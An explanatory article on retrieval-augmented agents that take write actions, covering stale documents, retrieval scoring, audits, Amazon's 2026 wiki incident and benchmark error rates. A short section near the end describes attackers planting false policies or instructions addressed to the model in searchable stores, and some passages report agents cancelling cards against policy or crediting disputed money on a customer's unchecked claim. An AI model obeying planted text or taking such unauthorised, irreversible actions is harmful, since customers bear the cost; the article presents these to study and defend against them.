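# Retrieval-augmented models that take actions: how small context errors become wrong decisions

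## How a model that looks things up comes to take actions

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text, a small piece at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. But the training stops at some date and rarely includes a company's private records. If someone asks such a model for a particular bank's rule on lost cards, it will produce a plausible rule that may not be the one the bank uses.

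Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system searches a store of documents or records and gives the model the results along with the request, so that the model can use them in its answer. In *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, Xu (2026) credits such designs with tying claims to evidence and leaving intermediate material that people can inspect. Both benefits depend on what the store contains. If a page is outdated, a model can work as designed, repeat the page faithfully, and still give a wrong answer.

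The model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request with the name of a tool and values for the fields the tool requires, and ordinary software carries out the request. Some tool calls only read information, such as a search or a look at an account balance. A write action is a tool call that changes something outside the model, such as making a payment, setting a new password or deleting a file.

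An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses a tool call, reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the code around it. The harness assembles the model's input text, processes its output, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task. The model's context is everything available to it when it makes a decision, including the instructions, the request, retrieved text, tool results, stored notes and its own earlier steps.

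### One request, from search query to database change

In an invented but realistic example, a bank gives its customer-service assistant access to card accounts. Somebody has published a new policy page on lost cards but forgotten to remove the old one from the store that the assistant searches. Under the old policy, the assistant should cancel a lost card at once. Under the new one, it should freeze the card for 48 hours, unless the account shows transactions that the customer does not recognise, in which case it should cancel. The bank can lift a freeze with a single command, but it cannot reverse a cancellation. The customer has to wait for a replacement card by post, and subscriptions that charge the old number start to fail.

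A customer writes that she has lost her card. The harness places her message in the context, along with the bank's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model first makes a read-only tool call, searching the policy store for something like "lost card procedure". The search software compares this query with the passages in the store and returns the closest matches. The old and new policy pages use nearly the same words, so comparing the wording does little to separate them, and this time the old page ranks first and the new one is not returned. The harness adds the old page to the context. That page doesn't include a check of recent transactions, so the model never requests them, though the customer would have recognised every one.

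The next output is a write action that calls the tool for cancelling cards and fills in two fields, the card's identifier and the reason, "lost". Before running the request, software confirms that the tool exists, that the identifier belongs to this customer, and that "lost" is an accepted reason. Xu recommends checks of this kind because they limit the damage from things a model makes up, and they would stop a request with an imaginary tool or a malformed card number. They don't help here, because a cancellation that the current policy forbids is as well formed as one that it requires.

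The database changes the card's status from active to cancelled and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the context and calls the model again. The model orders a replacement and tells the customer that her card is now safely cancelled. No component has malfunctioned in a way that would set off an alarm.

Xu describes the same loop in general terms. At each step *t* the system takes an observation *o* from the environment *E* and retrieves relevant material *m* from its memory *M*. The model, which Xu calls the policy and writes as π, proposes an action on the basis of *o* and *m*. A set of verifiers *V* checks the proposal, and a tool from the set *T* executes whatever passes as the action *a*, which changes the environment. The system then updates its memory:

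M(t+1) = Update(M(t), o(t), a(t), E(t+1))

The last term matters most for a system that can act, because the agent's memory at the next step depends on the state of the world after its own action.

### Four links between a page and a cancelled card

There are four stages between the old page and the dead card: context, interpretation, decision and action. An error can occur at any of them.

The error in the lost-card case was in the context. A context error is a defect that leaves the context looking normal even though it is outdated, incomplete, about the wrong thing, contradictory or irrelevant. The old policy page was stale, meaning it was true when written but no longer true when used, and nothing on the page looked wrong.

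Interpretation is what the model takes the context to mean, and it can be wrong even when the documents are correct. If the search had returned the current page, the model might still have mistaken a pending hotel charge that the customer made herself for an unrecognised transaction, or read the 48 hours as the bank's deadline to cancel.

At the decision stage, the model chooses what to do, and its options include asking a question or handing the case to a person. Even if it has found the right page and read it correctly, it could still cancel the card because the customer sounded frightened and cancelling seemed more helpful. It could also freeze the card without asking which transactions she recognises.

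Action means carrying out the choice. If the customer has two cards, the system may freeze the one she still has instead of the missing one. A request may also time out after the database has processed it. The harness then sends it again, which has no further effect if the request was to freeze a card but moves the money twice if it was a transfer.

In Xu's notation, the context is *o* and *m*, and the action belongs to *V* and *T*. Interpretation and decision both happen inside π, which maps the context to a proposed action and need not output a separate interpretation. The boundary between them is therefore hard to observe from outside and sometimes arguable. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Cleaning the document store does not help a model that misreads the word "unless". If the search left out a page, the model cannot make up for it by reading the other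 pages well.

### What changes when the output is an action

If the bank's assistant could only answer questions, the old page would have led it to give bad advice, and the customer might have searched her other coat before following it. An answer has no effect until someone reads it, but an agent can act without that check. Removing the check saves labour, which is largely why people build agents. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the harness loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person to guide each step.

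Reversibility also starts to matter. Xu places actions on a scale from low-risk, read-only queries to high-risk, irreversible operations such as writes, deployments and payments. Xu recommends that agents carry out low-risk actions with little deliberation, but verify further, gather more evidence or ask a person to confirm before high-risk ones. The principle is sensible, but the examples are too coarse for the bank. Freezing a card and cancelling it are both write actions, but only the cancellation is irreversible, in the sense that nobody can fully undo its effects at acceptable cost. A designer who sorted tools only by whether they read or write would put both commands under the same rule.

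The third change is that the result of an action becomes context for the next step. After the mistaken cancellation, the bank's database holds the status "cancelled". An agent that checks its work against the database will find an accurate record of the mistaken cancellation, and its later actions, such as ordering the replacement, will be consistent with that record. If the harness also stores a note that lost cards call for cancellation, the next customer's case will begin with the old rule in place, even if somebody has since removed the old page.

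Feedback can also help an agent correct its mistakes. Van Duijn and colleagues include it in their definition of an agent, which observes the effects of its actions and adapts. A rejected command or an angry reply may well lead a model to correct an error. But this kind of correction requires some sign that something went wrong, and a mistaken cancellation that goes through is reported to the model as a success.

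### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a defect that can cause trouble, such as the old page still in the bank's searchable store. An error is a wrong state inside the running system. Here, the old rule appears in the context as the bank's current rule, and a proposal to cancel the card soon follows. A failure is a departure from correct service that somebody outside the system could notice, in this case that the bank cancelled a card it should have frozen.

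A fault may lie dormant for months, since the old page does no harm until a search returns it. An error may also occur without causing a failure. If a customer has lost her card and has unrecognised transactions, the old and current pages both lead to cancellation, so the assistant does the right thing even when it relies on the old one. The two pages lead to different actions only for customers without suspicious transactions, so only their cards are wrongly cancelled because of the stale page. A bank that counted wrongly cancelled cards would therefore undercount how often its assistant used the wrong policy, and the gap would be widest among customers with fraud on their accounts.

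The opposite mistake, freezing a card when the policy requires cancellation, is less serious. A wrong cancellation can't be undone, but a freeze already blocks new payments, and the bank can still cancel the card an hour later.

The same problem can also be a fault in one system and a failure of another. The old page is a fault for the assistant, but it is a failure for the people who maintain the bank's policies, because their process should have withdrawn it. The cause assigned to an incident therefore depends partly on where the investigator stops tracing it back, and people with different stakes may stop in different places.

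### Amazon's outdated wiki, March 2026

A public dispute of this kind followed a bad week for Amazon's retail website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports four high-severity incidents that week. In the longest, on 5 March, shoppers could not reach checkout, account information or prices for six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking service Downdetector during an outage early that month, which Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment".

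The Financial Times had seen internal papers for a meeting about the outages on 10 March. According to Rogelberg's summary of its report, the papers described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes before deployment, and pieces such as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* spread the claim. Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. She also relays CNBC's account of a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that safeguards for the use of generative AI were not yet fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes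 to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon publicly disputed much of this. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nonetheless called the cause unrelated to AI, explaining that its systems had allowed an engineering team's user error to have a broader impact than it should have had. The company also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools and that its cloud business, AWS, was involved. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

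The two sides differ more in tone than in substance about the cause. The outdated wiki was a fault that reached an engineer's work through the tool's advice. A second fault, weak containment, let the engineer's mistake spread, and the outage was the failure. Amazon calls only the weak containment the "cause". That view has some merit, because containment determines how large an outage becomes, and a company can repair it whoever or whatever gave the bad advice. But "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept as a description of how the incident began, since by Amazon's own account the engineer was following an AI tool's advice.

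The disagreement over approval rules is harder to resolve. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. A rule that covered all changes to those systems, whether or not engineers used AI, would be compatible with Amazon's denial that it made a special rule for AI. But the denial would still conflict with the Financial Times's report of a senior sign-off requirement, so one of those two accounts must be wrong.

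Amazon does not say which outage the wiki contributed to. Roytburg's headline blames the old wiki for the website's crashes, but Amazon concedes only that it contributed to a single incident. NDTV links one of the outages to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, which may or may not be the same event. This evidence is not enough to blame the six-hour outage on the wiki.

Amazon has confirmed that an AI tool inferred advice from a stale document and that an engineer acted on it, with consequences for a live system. Its statement does not include the text of the wiki page, the wording of the advice or a description of what the engineer did, so it establishes that this can happen in a large and technically capable company but gives little indication of how often. Roytburg quotes the statement with "an agent" where Amazon wrote "an AI tool", but in both versions a person took the last step. The engineer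 could, in principle, have opened the wiki page and looked at its date, though Amazon does not say whether the tool showed where its advice came from. Having a person between the tool and the system did not prevent the incident, and how much human review achieves in general depends on what the reviewer can see and has time to check.

With the bank's assistant, no one fills the engineer's role. The assistant's request goes straight to the card database, so the customer is the first person to read anything, when she gets a message confirming that her card no longer exists.

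## Checking the documents and records the model will rely on

The bank in the lost-card example could have found its old policy page before it gave the assistant a tool for cancelling cards, just by typing "lost card procedure" into the assistant's own search and reading the results. An audit of the model's documents and records largely consists of repeating this check for the requests that lead to write actions. People run the searches and compare the results with what is true today. They have to read the passages because the score that decides which ones reach the model does not reflect most of their defects.

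### How a search ranks text

Software first cuts the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, and then ranks the passages against each query. Keyword search ranks them by the words they share with the query. The usual formula, BM25, gives a passage *d* this score for a query *q*:

score(q, d) = Σ idf(w) × (k + 1) × tf(w, d) / (tf(w, d) + k × (1 − b + b × length(d) / average length))

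The sum runs over the words *w* in the query, and tf(w, d) is the number of times *w* occurs in the passage. The factor idf(w) = log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) gives rare words more weight. Here *N* is the number of passages in the store, and *n* is the number that contain *w*. The constant *k* limits how much repetition raises the score, and *b* sets how strongly the formula favours short passages. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026), a study of the facts that assistants store about people, uses a variant with *k* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75.

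Embedding search uses a second model to turn the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A passage's score is usually the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's, which is 1 when the directions coincide. Embedding search can match a "missing" card to a page about "lost" cards, which keyword search would overlook. It is weaker on exact codes. Redis, a database company, gives the example of the product codes SKU-4815 and SKU-4816, which embedding search alone has trouble telling apart. Many systems therefore combine embedding search with keyword search.

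Neither score takes into account a passage's date or whether it contains the whole rule. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company changes a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions score almost the same against a customer's question. BM25 favours short passages, so half a rule can outscore the full rule. A search also normally returns its best matches even if none is good. When Deng and Sinchaisri made 60 requests that their store couldn't answer, every ranking method without an extra check returned the corresponding fact about someone else.

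Embedding search may also return different passages for the same query, because large indexes use approximate matching to save time. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) ran 50 queries 20 times each on 1,060 documents, and the set of results varied for 40 of the queries. They deliberately rebuilt the index in shuffled order between runs, so the figure comes from a stress test. Even so, an auditor should save the passages the model received, because a later search may not reproduce them.

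### Old versions that stay in the store

Old versions accumulate because publishing a new page and withdrawing the previous one are separate jobs, often done by different people. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated version first, using Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Murshed stored every version and asked for the current value in questions that named the person but not the answer. On 468 such facts, embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions and keyword search for 59%, about the same as picking a version at random. Every fact in the test had changed, so these error rates don't apply to an ordinary store, where most pages have no earlier version.

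Similarity is a poor guide to which stored texts a new one contradicts and should replace. "The timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds" are nearly identical, while an accurate paraphrase may share few words with the original. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared labelled pairs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.812 for contradictions and 0.800 for restatements. With 22 pairs of one kind and 32 of the other, that gap is too small to support Yadav's claim that contradictions are more similar, but it suggests that no threshold would separate the two well. When Yadav required a small model to answer from ordinary retrieval, it gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the test. Each of the four tests had only 20 to 30 items, and Yadav was comparing retrieval with his own product.

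One easy remedy is to sort the best matches by date. In Murshed's test, this raised the share of questions with the current version in first place from 46% to 93%. But both the old and current versions were still among the first five results for 97% of questions, and one of the two models tested answered less accurately when the results were sorted. Printing the year beside each statement largely fixed this, and it takes almost no effort if the years are right.

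Removing superseded versions from the searchable store deals with the problem earlier, but a person or program must recognise that two texts concern the same fact. Murshed's simplest method looked for the subject's full name. It put the current version first for 97% of questions when every statement repeated the full name, but for 17% when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Giving documents permanent identifiers and version numbers avoids this difficulty.

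AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information* recommends recording when each document entered the store and flagging those past an age limit. That catches a store nobody has refreshed, but a system that reloads every page nightly could stamp a five-year-old policy with yesterday's date. Validity dates, which give the period in which a text applies, are more useful. A policy published in October may not take effect until January, so the newest version is not always the current one. Even in January, the old policy may still govern a purchase made in December, so the company should archive it with its dates rather than delete it. The people who write the policies have to supply these dates, and they often cannot know when a rule will end.

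Some information changes too fast for these checks. AWS advises looking up prices, stock and system status in the authoritative source at the time of the request, and the same should apply to account balances. In the same guidance, AWS suggests that when retrieval fails, an agent should continue from the model's general knowledge and admit the uncertainty. That may be acceptable when the agent is only answering a question, but general knowledge is a bad basis for an action such as cancelling someone's card.

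### Medical guidance and copied notes

In medicine, a stale document may be official guidance from a health authority. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which dated official sources show that the guidance had reversed. In tests on twelve models, outdated documents turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Recent medical reversals were harder for the models than long-established ones, probably because their training text contains plenty of the old advice and little of the new. If so, the contents of the document store matter most for recent reversals, where the model's own knowledge offers the least protection.

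A hospital could use the method to audit its document store. Its pharmacists and doctors would list the reversals from the past few years that affect doses, drug combinations or referrals, then search the store for each one and see which version comes back. The list would be short enough to check completely, and it would cover pages especially likely to cause harm.

Patient records are harder to check, because no authority announces that one person's medication has changed. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's blood thinner on Tuesday and records the change in a note. On Thursday a colleague copies Monday's note, including its medication list, into a new one and adds a line about a wound. Thursday's note has the latest date but an outdated list. Sorting by date would put it first, and a rule that kept only the newest note would remove Tuesday's correct one. An agent that prepares repeat prescriptions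 should therefore read the prescribing system, where each drug has a start and a stop date, and treat medication lists in notes as historical.

### Rules separated from their exceptions

The bank's 48-hour freeze has an exception for unrecognised transactions. If the software splits documents after a fixed number of words, one passage may end at "48 hours" and the next begin with "unless". The second passage may contain neither "lost" nor "card", so it ranks low under both methods and the model receives the rule without its exception. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but it missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country".

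Leung and colleagues at Layer 6 AI sorted the errors of a retrieval-augmented system into 16 types. The system gave 832 wrong answers to 3,108 English questions. The main cause was text cut off from its context in 207 cases and a relevant passage missed by the search in another 229. Fabrication, which gets most of the public attention, was the main cause of only 34. These counts are rough, because a language model assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators on the error type in just 40% of cases. The researchers then cut the text at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model. Together, these changes reduced the wrong answers to 534, but the researchers did not test them separately. The 16 types also leave out faults in the documents themselves, so none would apply to a system that accurately repeated an outdated page.

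To check for lost exceptions, an auditor can list the exceptions to each rule that governs a write action, search in the words a customer would use, and see whether the search returns every exception. If some are missing, the engineers can split documents at headings, repeat the document's title at the top of each passage, or return neighbouring passages together. It is often simplest to leave a one-page policy whole. However, longer passages bring in unrelated text, which can weaken the match with the query and mislead the model.

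Summaries can also lose exceptions. "Freeze lost cards for 48 hours" is right for most customers but wrong for those with fraud on their accounts. Yadav tested a version of his system that merged similar notes and gave the model compressed facts instead of the original sentences. It answered 62% of questions about a software project correctly, compared with 82% for the version that kept the notes separate and the sentences whole. A system can still search summaries if it then gives the model the source text, though this makes the context longer. Software can also flag any summary that leaves out a number or a word such as "unless", "only" or "except" that appears in the source.

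Sometimes the exception is in a different document. *Why AI Agents Get the Right Facts but the Wrong Answer*, a post by Shanmugam and Deb on Salesforce's engineering blog, describes an invented customer who wants to return a broken washing machine after the normal 90 days. The product catalogue classes the machine as a major appliance, which has a 120-day window. An exceptions page limits that window to purchases over $500 by Gold or Platinum members. The machine cost $899 and the customer database lists her as a Gold member, so she qualifies. But nothing in her message resembles the catalogue entry or the membership record, so a search on her words finds only the general policy and the purchase.

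Shanmugam and Deb propose a knowledge graph, a network of linked records that software can follow from the machine to its product class, then to the rule and the membership. They report no measurements of how well it works. Someone who understands the business has to check the design, because a graph that omits the membership condition cannot distinguish customers who qualify from those who don't. A company with only a few write actions can more simply list the facts each one requires. Code then holds back a decision on a return until the product class, price, purchase date and membership are all in the context.

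### The right text about the wrong customer

Deng and Sinchaisri tested whether an assistant could find facts to complete messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". Even after they removed outdated facts, 145 of the 1,200 contexts (12%) contained the corresponding fact about another person with the same first name. In 94 of those, the right person's fact ranked first and the wrong person's ranked lower, so an auditor who read only the top result would have missed them.

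A strict filter that allowed only facts about the person in the conversation removed every wrong-person error, but it found only 2% of the facts that users wanted about anyone else. A softer rule, which weighed how closely each candidate fact was connected to the conversation, cut the wrong-person rate to 3% and still found nearly all of those facts. The softer rule did not work on a public collection of conversations in which different speakers were all stored as "john".

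A bank or hospital can do better by filtering records by account or patient number. The database query should apply this filter using the identity established at login, not a name that the model extracted from a message. Deng and Sinchaisri caution that their rules affect ranking and do not control access to private information.

Products and countries need similar filters. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a question about version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming tool, for which ordinary retrieval mixed in passages from an earlier and a later version. The newest page is the wrong one here because the user runs an older release. The work on self-aware embeddings cites 90% accuracy for VersionRAG, which routes each question to the right version, compared with 58% for plain retrieval. These filters depend on labels, which old documents often lack. A strict country filter would drop an unlabelled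 worldwide policy, so the designers must decide whether a missing label means "everywhere" or "unknown".

### Documents that contradict each other

Two documents can both be in force and still disagree. A support handbook may promise refunds within 30 days while the terms of sale allow 14. If a search returns both, the model has to choose between them, and if it returns only one, nobody sees the contradiction. An auditor can look for pairs of passages on the same subject that give different numbers, dates or instructions. A language model can help draft the list, but the people responsible for the documents should resolve the contradictions.

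Letting the model choose between conflicting statements is risky even when the correct one is in its context. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) replaced one irrelevant statement out of four with an obsolete one, and accuracy fell from 100% to 45% for one model and to 88% for another. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) also attribute failures to resolving conflicts and writing the answer in a single step.

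Ordinary code can settle many conflicts beforehand. It can discard passages outside their validity dates, then those for other countries or products, and then rank the rest by source, so that the terms of sale override the handbook and a live database overrides both. If two passages of equal rank still conflict, the code should mark the question as unresolved and notify their owners. Recency is a poor tie-breaker, since a casual help page from last week should not override a contract from last year. The organisation must first decide which sources take priority, which is usually harder than writing the code because the conflict between documents may reflect a disagreement between departments.

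### Notes that an agent keeps

An agent that stores notes between sessions creates outdated text of its own. Deng and Sinchaisri found an outdated value in 70% of contexts when the store kept every note, usually beside the current value. Their benchmark revised 80% of its facts, so the rate should be lower for ordinary notes. With update rules, they found no outdated values in 1,200 contexts and calculated a true rate of at most about 0.5%.

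The rules give each note a key, such as "Alex, standup time", and a new note with the same key retires the old one. If the system misses that two notes share a key, both stay active. When the researchers introduced this error at a rate of 20%, outdated values appeared in 37% of contexts. If the system gives a note the wrong key, it can retire an unrelated fact that is still true. At the same 20% rate, this error lost the current value for 23% of queries. A lost fact is harder to notice than a conflict because there are no competing values to compare.

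Four language models recognised at least 98% of the keys in reworded messages, while a simple rule recognised 81%. But the rule produced a context with the current fact and no wrong one for 78% of queries, compared with 56% to 64% for the models. The rule missed more updates, but it never filed a note under the wrong key. In a small test on open-ended conversations, with no list of possible keys supplied, no method linked the old and new statements in more than about 6% of cases.

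Memory products can still give a model outdated facts. Murshed tested three on 150 facts. Graphiti correctly marked most superseded facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks and put the current fact first for only 35% of questions, compared with 83% when Murshed applied them. Mem0 had a step for updating old memories in one release but not in a later one. LangMem, when paired with one of two models, combined old and new values into a single history. A buyer can test for such problems in minutes by storing two contradictory notes, asking a question and checking what the product returns. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade.

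Agents that can change accounts should not keep notes on anything a live system can supply. The notes they do keep should have an expiry date and a link to the source.

### Owners and review dates

All of these remedies need someone to maintain them. Usually, each document has a named owner who must confirm it by a set date, and it is removed from search if nobody does. This takes staff time and can create a new context error. If a correct page expires while its owner is on holiday, the search will return the next-best match, which may be worse. Owners need a warning before a page expires, and pages that irreversible actions rely on need a deputy owner. If one of those pages does expire, the system should suspend the action until someone has reviewed the page.

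Sulpovar and colleagues build such an arrangement into software. Under its stricter setting, a reviewer other than the author must approve a document before agents can read it, and the system records which version each agent read. That record is a form of provenance, the history of where a statement came from, in which version and when someone last checked it. The researchers tested the software with 30 questions on which archived and current documents disagreed. Selecting approved documents by their labels led to 29 correct answers. Keyword search led to 28 when it covered the archived versions too and 27 when it covered only the current ones. Removing the old versions therefore did not improve keyword search in this test, and differences of one or two questions are too small to show much. One of the failures was the expected problem, a confident answer taken from an archived standard. The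 argument for document owners and approval depends more on the risk of such errors than on the scores. The lead author works for the company that develops the software.

### A sample of 200 passages

To estimate how much of what its assistant reads is flawed, the bank should sample passages that the search returned for real requests, because a random sample of the store would include many pages that the search never returns. Suppose it draws 200 recent requests about cards and picks one returned passage at random from each. Taking several from the same request would make the sample look more informative than it is, since they often share a flaw. Reviewers compare each passage with the current policy or the live record and find 10 flawed, which gives an estimate of 5%.

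Another sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate, where *p* is the observed share, *n* the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. If the assistant reads 10,000 passages a month, between 270 and 900 of them could plausibly be flawed. Halving the width of the interval would take a sample of about 800 passages, which at ten minutes each means more than 130 hours of reading instead of 33.

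The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for flaws that reviewers miss, so two people should read part of the sample independently and compare their results. They should also record which flaws could change a write action. If 4 of the 10 could, the estimate for those is 2%, with an interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. If 5% of passages are flawed, the model receives five passages per request, and flaws occur independently, about 23% of requests include at least one flawed passage. The real figure would be lower if flawed passages tend to appear in the same requests.

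A sample of this kind cannot reveal a document that the search failed to return. To find missing documents, the bank has to start from the decisions in past cases. Reviewers take perhaps 50 cases, list every fact that the right action required, and check whether each one was in the context. This second audit would catch the washing machine case, which the first would miss because both retrieved passages were accurate.

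### Text that someone has planted

Some flawed text is planted deliberately. If outsiders can write to anything the system searches, such as reviews, support tickets, emails or shared pages, one of them can add a false policy or an instruction addressed to the model. This text reaches the context the same way a stale page does, and the attacker can word it to match the expected query so that it ranks well. Several of the same defences apply, especially limiting who can publish to the store and reviewing pages before agents can read them. The system that Sulpovar and colleagues describe can hold material fetched from outside in a separate area, and ordinary searches exclude that material until a reviewer approves it. The system can also detect later tampering with a document's history, but does not prevent it. The 5% estimate covers only accidental flaws, so it does not measure the risk from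 an attacker, who may need only one passage targeting the request that moves the most money.

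## Testing whether the model acts correctly on imperfect context

An audit of the bank's document store shows how often its assistant reads something flawed, but not how often the flaw leads to a wrong action. With the old policy page in its context, the assistant might cancel every lost card, or it might still ask about recent transactions, as a careful employee would, and freeze the card. The bank can find out before launch by running the same requests with and without the flaw.

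### The same request with two contexts

A paired test runs each case twice with the same customer message, account, tools and standing instructions. One run has the current policy page in the context. The other has the old page, edited so that only its rule for lost cards differs from the current one. Testers should keep the page's length, layout and place among the search results the same, or they cannot tell which difference changed the outcome.

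The testers connect the assistant to a copy of the card database so that it can act, and they restore the copy before every run. They score the final state of the database and ignore the assistant's description of its work, because the assistant could say "your card is now secure" after either freezing or cancelling a card. For most customers in the test, the correct result is that the missing card has the status "frozen" and every other record is unchanged.

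Some runs end with a question to the customer or with escalation, which means handing the case to a person instead of acting. Testers should count these runs separately, because an assistant could avoid every wrong action by escalating every case, which would make it useless.

Someone who knows the business has to decide the right result for each test case, rather than just copying it from the page the assistant will see. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give the example of an airline policy that offers compensation if a customer complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel". The airline meant to compensate anyone with a delayed flight, but an agent that follows the text refuses compensation to a customer who wants to keep her booking. The researchers call this "compliant but wrong", and a tester who took the right answer from the policy text would mark it correct.

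For each case in which the written policy differed from the real requirement, Choi and colleagues also wrote three variants: a simpler one, one with a different customer, and one with a distraction such as a change of subject. The variants are worth copying because a repair that works only on the original case may have fixed just that customer's wording.

### Calculating the pass-through rate

The pass-through rate is the rate of wrong actions with a flawed context minus the rate with a sound one, measured on the same cases. Suppose the bank tests 200 lost-card cases. The model takes a wrong action in 6 of them (3%) when given the current page and in 88 (44%) when given the old page, so the pass-through rate is 41 percentage points.

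Subtracting the 3% matters because the assistant makes some mistakes whatever it reads. Pairing the cases also makes the estimate more precise than testing two separate groups of customers, because easy and difficult cases are equally common on both sides. Suppose 84 cases went wrong only with the old page, 2 only with the current page, and 4 with both. Writing *b* for the 84, *c* for the 2 and *n* for the 200 cases, an approximate 95% interval for the rate is:

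(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives 34 to 48 points. The old page apparently helped in the 2 cases in *c*. These could be customers with unrecognised transactions, for whom the old rule happens to give the right result.

Customers with unrecognised transactions also lower the pass-through rate, because the old page could not harm them. If 50 of the 200 customers were in this group and all 88 errors fell on the other 150, the error rate among those 150 would be 59%. The test set therefore needs the same mix of cases as real requests, or the bank should report the two groups separately.

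To estimate the overall error rate, the bank combines the test with its audit. If 5% of contexts contain the old page, the calculation is:

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 44% = 5.05%

Out of 10,000 requests, about 505 would end in a wrong action. Around 205 of those would not have happened if the model had been given the current page. The other 300 would have happened anyway, so a perfect document store would remove less than half of the errors in this example.

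The 5% in the formula has to be the share of whole contexts that contain a flaw. In the earlier audit, 5% of individual passages were flawed, so with five passages per request, up to 23% of contexts could include a flawed one. Putting 23% into the formula gives an overall error rate of about 12%, but that assumes every flaw does as much harm as the old lost-card rule, and an outdated branch opening time would probably do none. The bank needs a separate pass-through rate for each kind of flaw that could change a write action, starting with the irreversible actions.

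If the assistant makes no errors in 200 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by the number of cases). At that rate, it would make about 150 mistakes in 10,000 cancellations.

### Errors that remain with the right documents

The 3% error rate in the lost-card example is invented and suits a short task with one clear rule. Published error rates on longer banking tasks are far higher, even with sound context.

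Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a fictional bank with 698 documents on 21 product categories and wrote 97 customer-service tasks for it. The average task needs information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest needs 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 become usable only when it finds their names in the documents, so a failed search can leave it unable to act. A second language model plays the customer from a script. The script may have the customer say, after the agent has frozen three cards, that one of them was in a jacket pocket. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and the transaction history require the agent to cancel it. An attempt succeeds only if the bank's database ends in the correct state.

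Pass^1 is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed. The best pass^1 was 25.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, searching the documents with command-line tools. No combination of model and search method had a pass^4 above 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks.

If every task had been equally difficult, a 25.5% success rate would have produced a pass^4 of 0.4% (0.255^4). The actual figure is much higher because the models solved some tasks nearly every time and others never. A company could use such results to choose which tasks to hand over, but four successes are weak evidence, since an agent that fails one time in five will still pass four attempts in a row 41% of the time.

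Shi and colleagues then removed the search and put exactly the documents each task required into the context. Two independent reviewers had checked that these documents were sufficient. Even with every necessary document, the best model in this condition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in only 39.7% of attempts and had a pass^4 of 26.8%.

Those failures must have arisen in interpretation, decision or action, because missing documents cannot explain them. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents handle the requests in the order she mentioned them. In another, the system shows that a dispute is under review, but the customer claims that the bank has approved it, and many agents credit the money without checking.

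One wrong call among nine or ten is enough to fail a task, so the model may have got most individual steps right even though it failed about 60% of tasks. The researchers also used a language model to sort the failures from all their set-ups by cause, but the four causes they describe cover fewer than half of them. The result still limits what better search could achieve. Supplying the right documents raised GPT-5.2's score from 25.5% to 32.7% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 24.7% to 39.7%. For both models, more failures remained than perfect retrieval removed.

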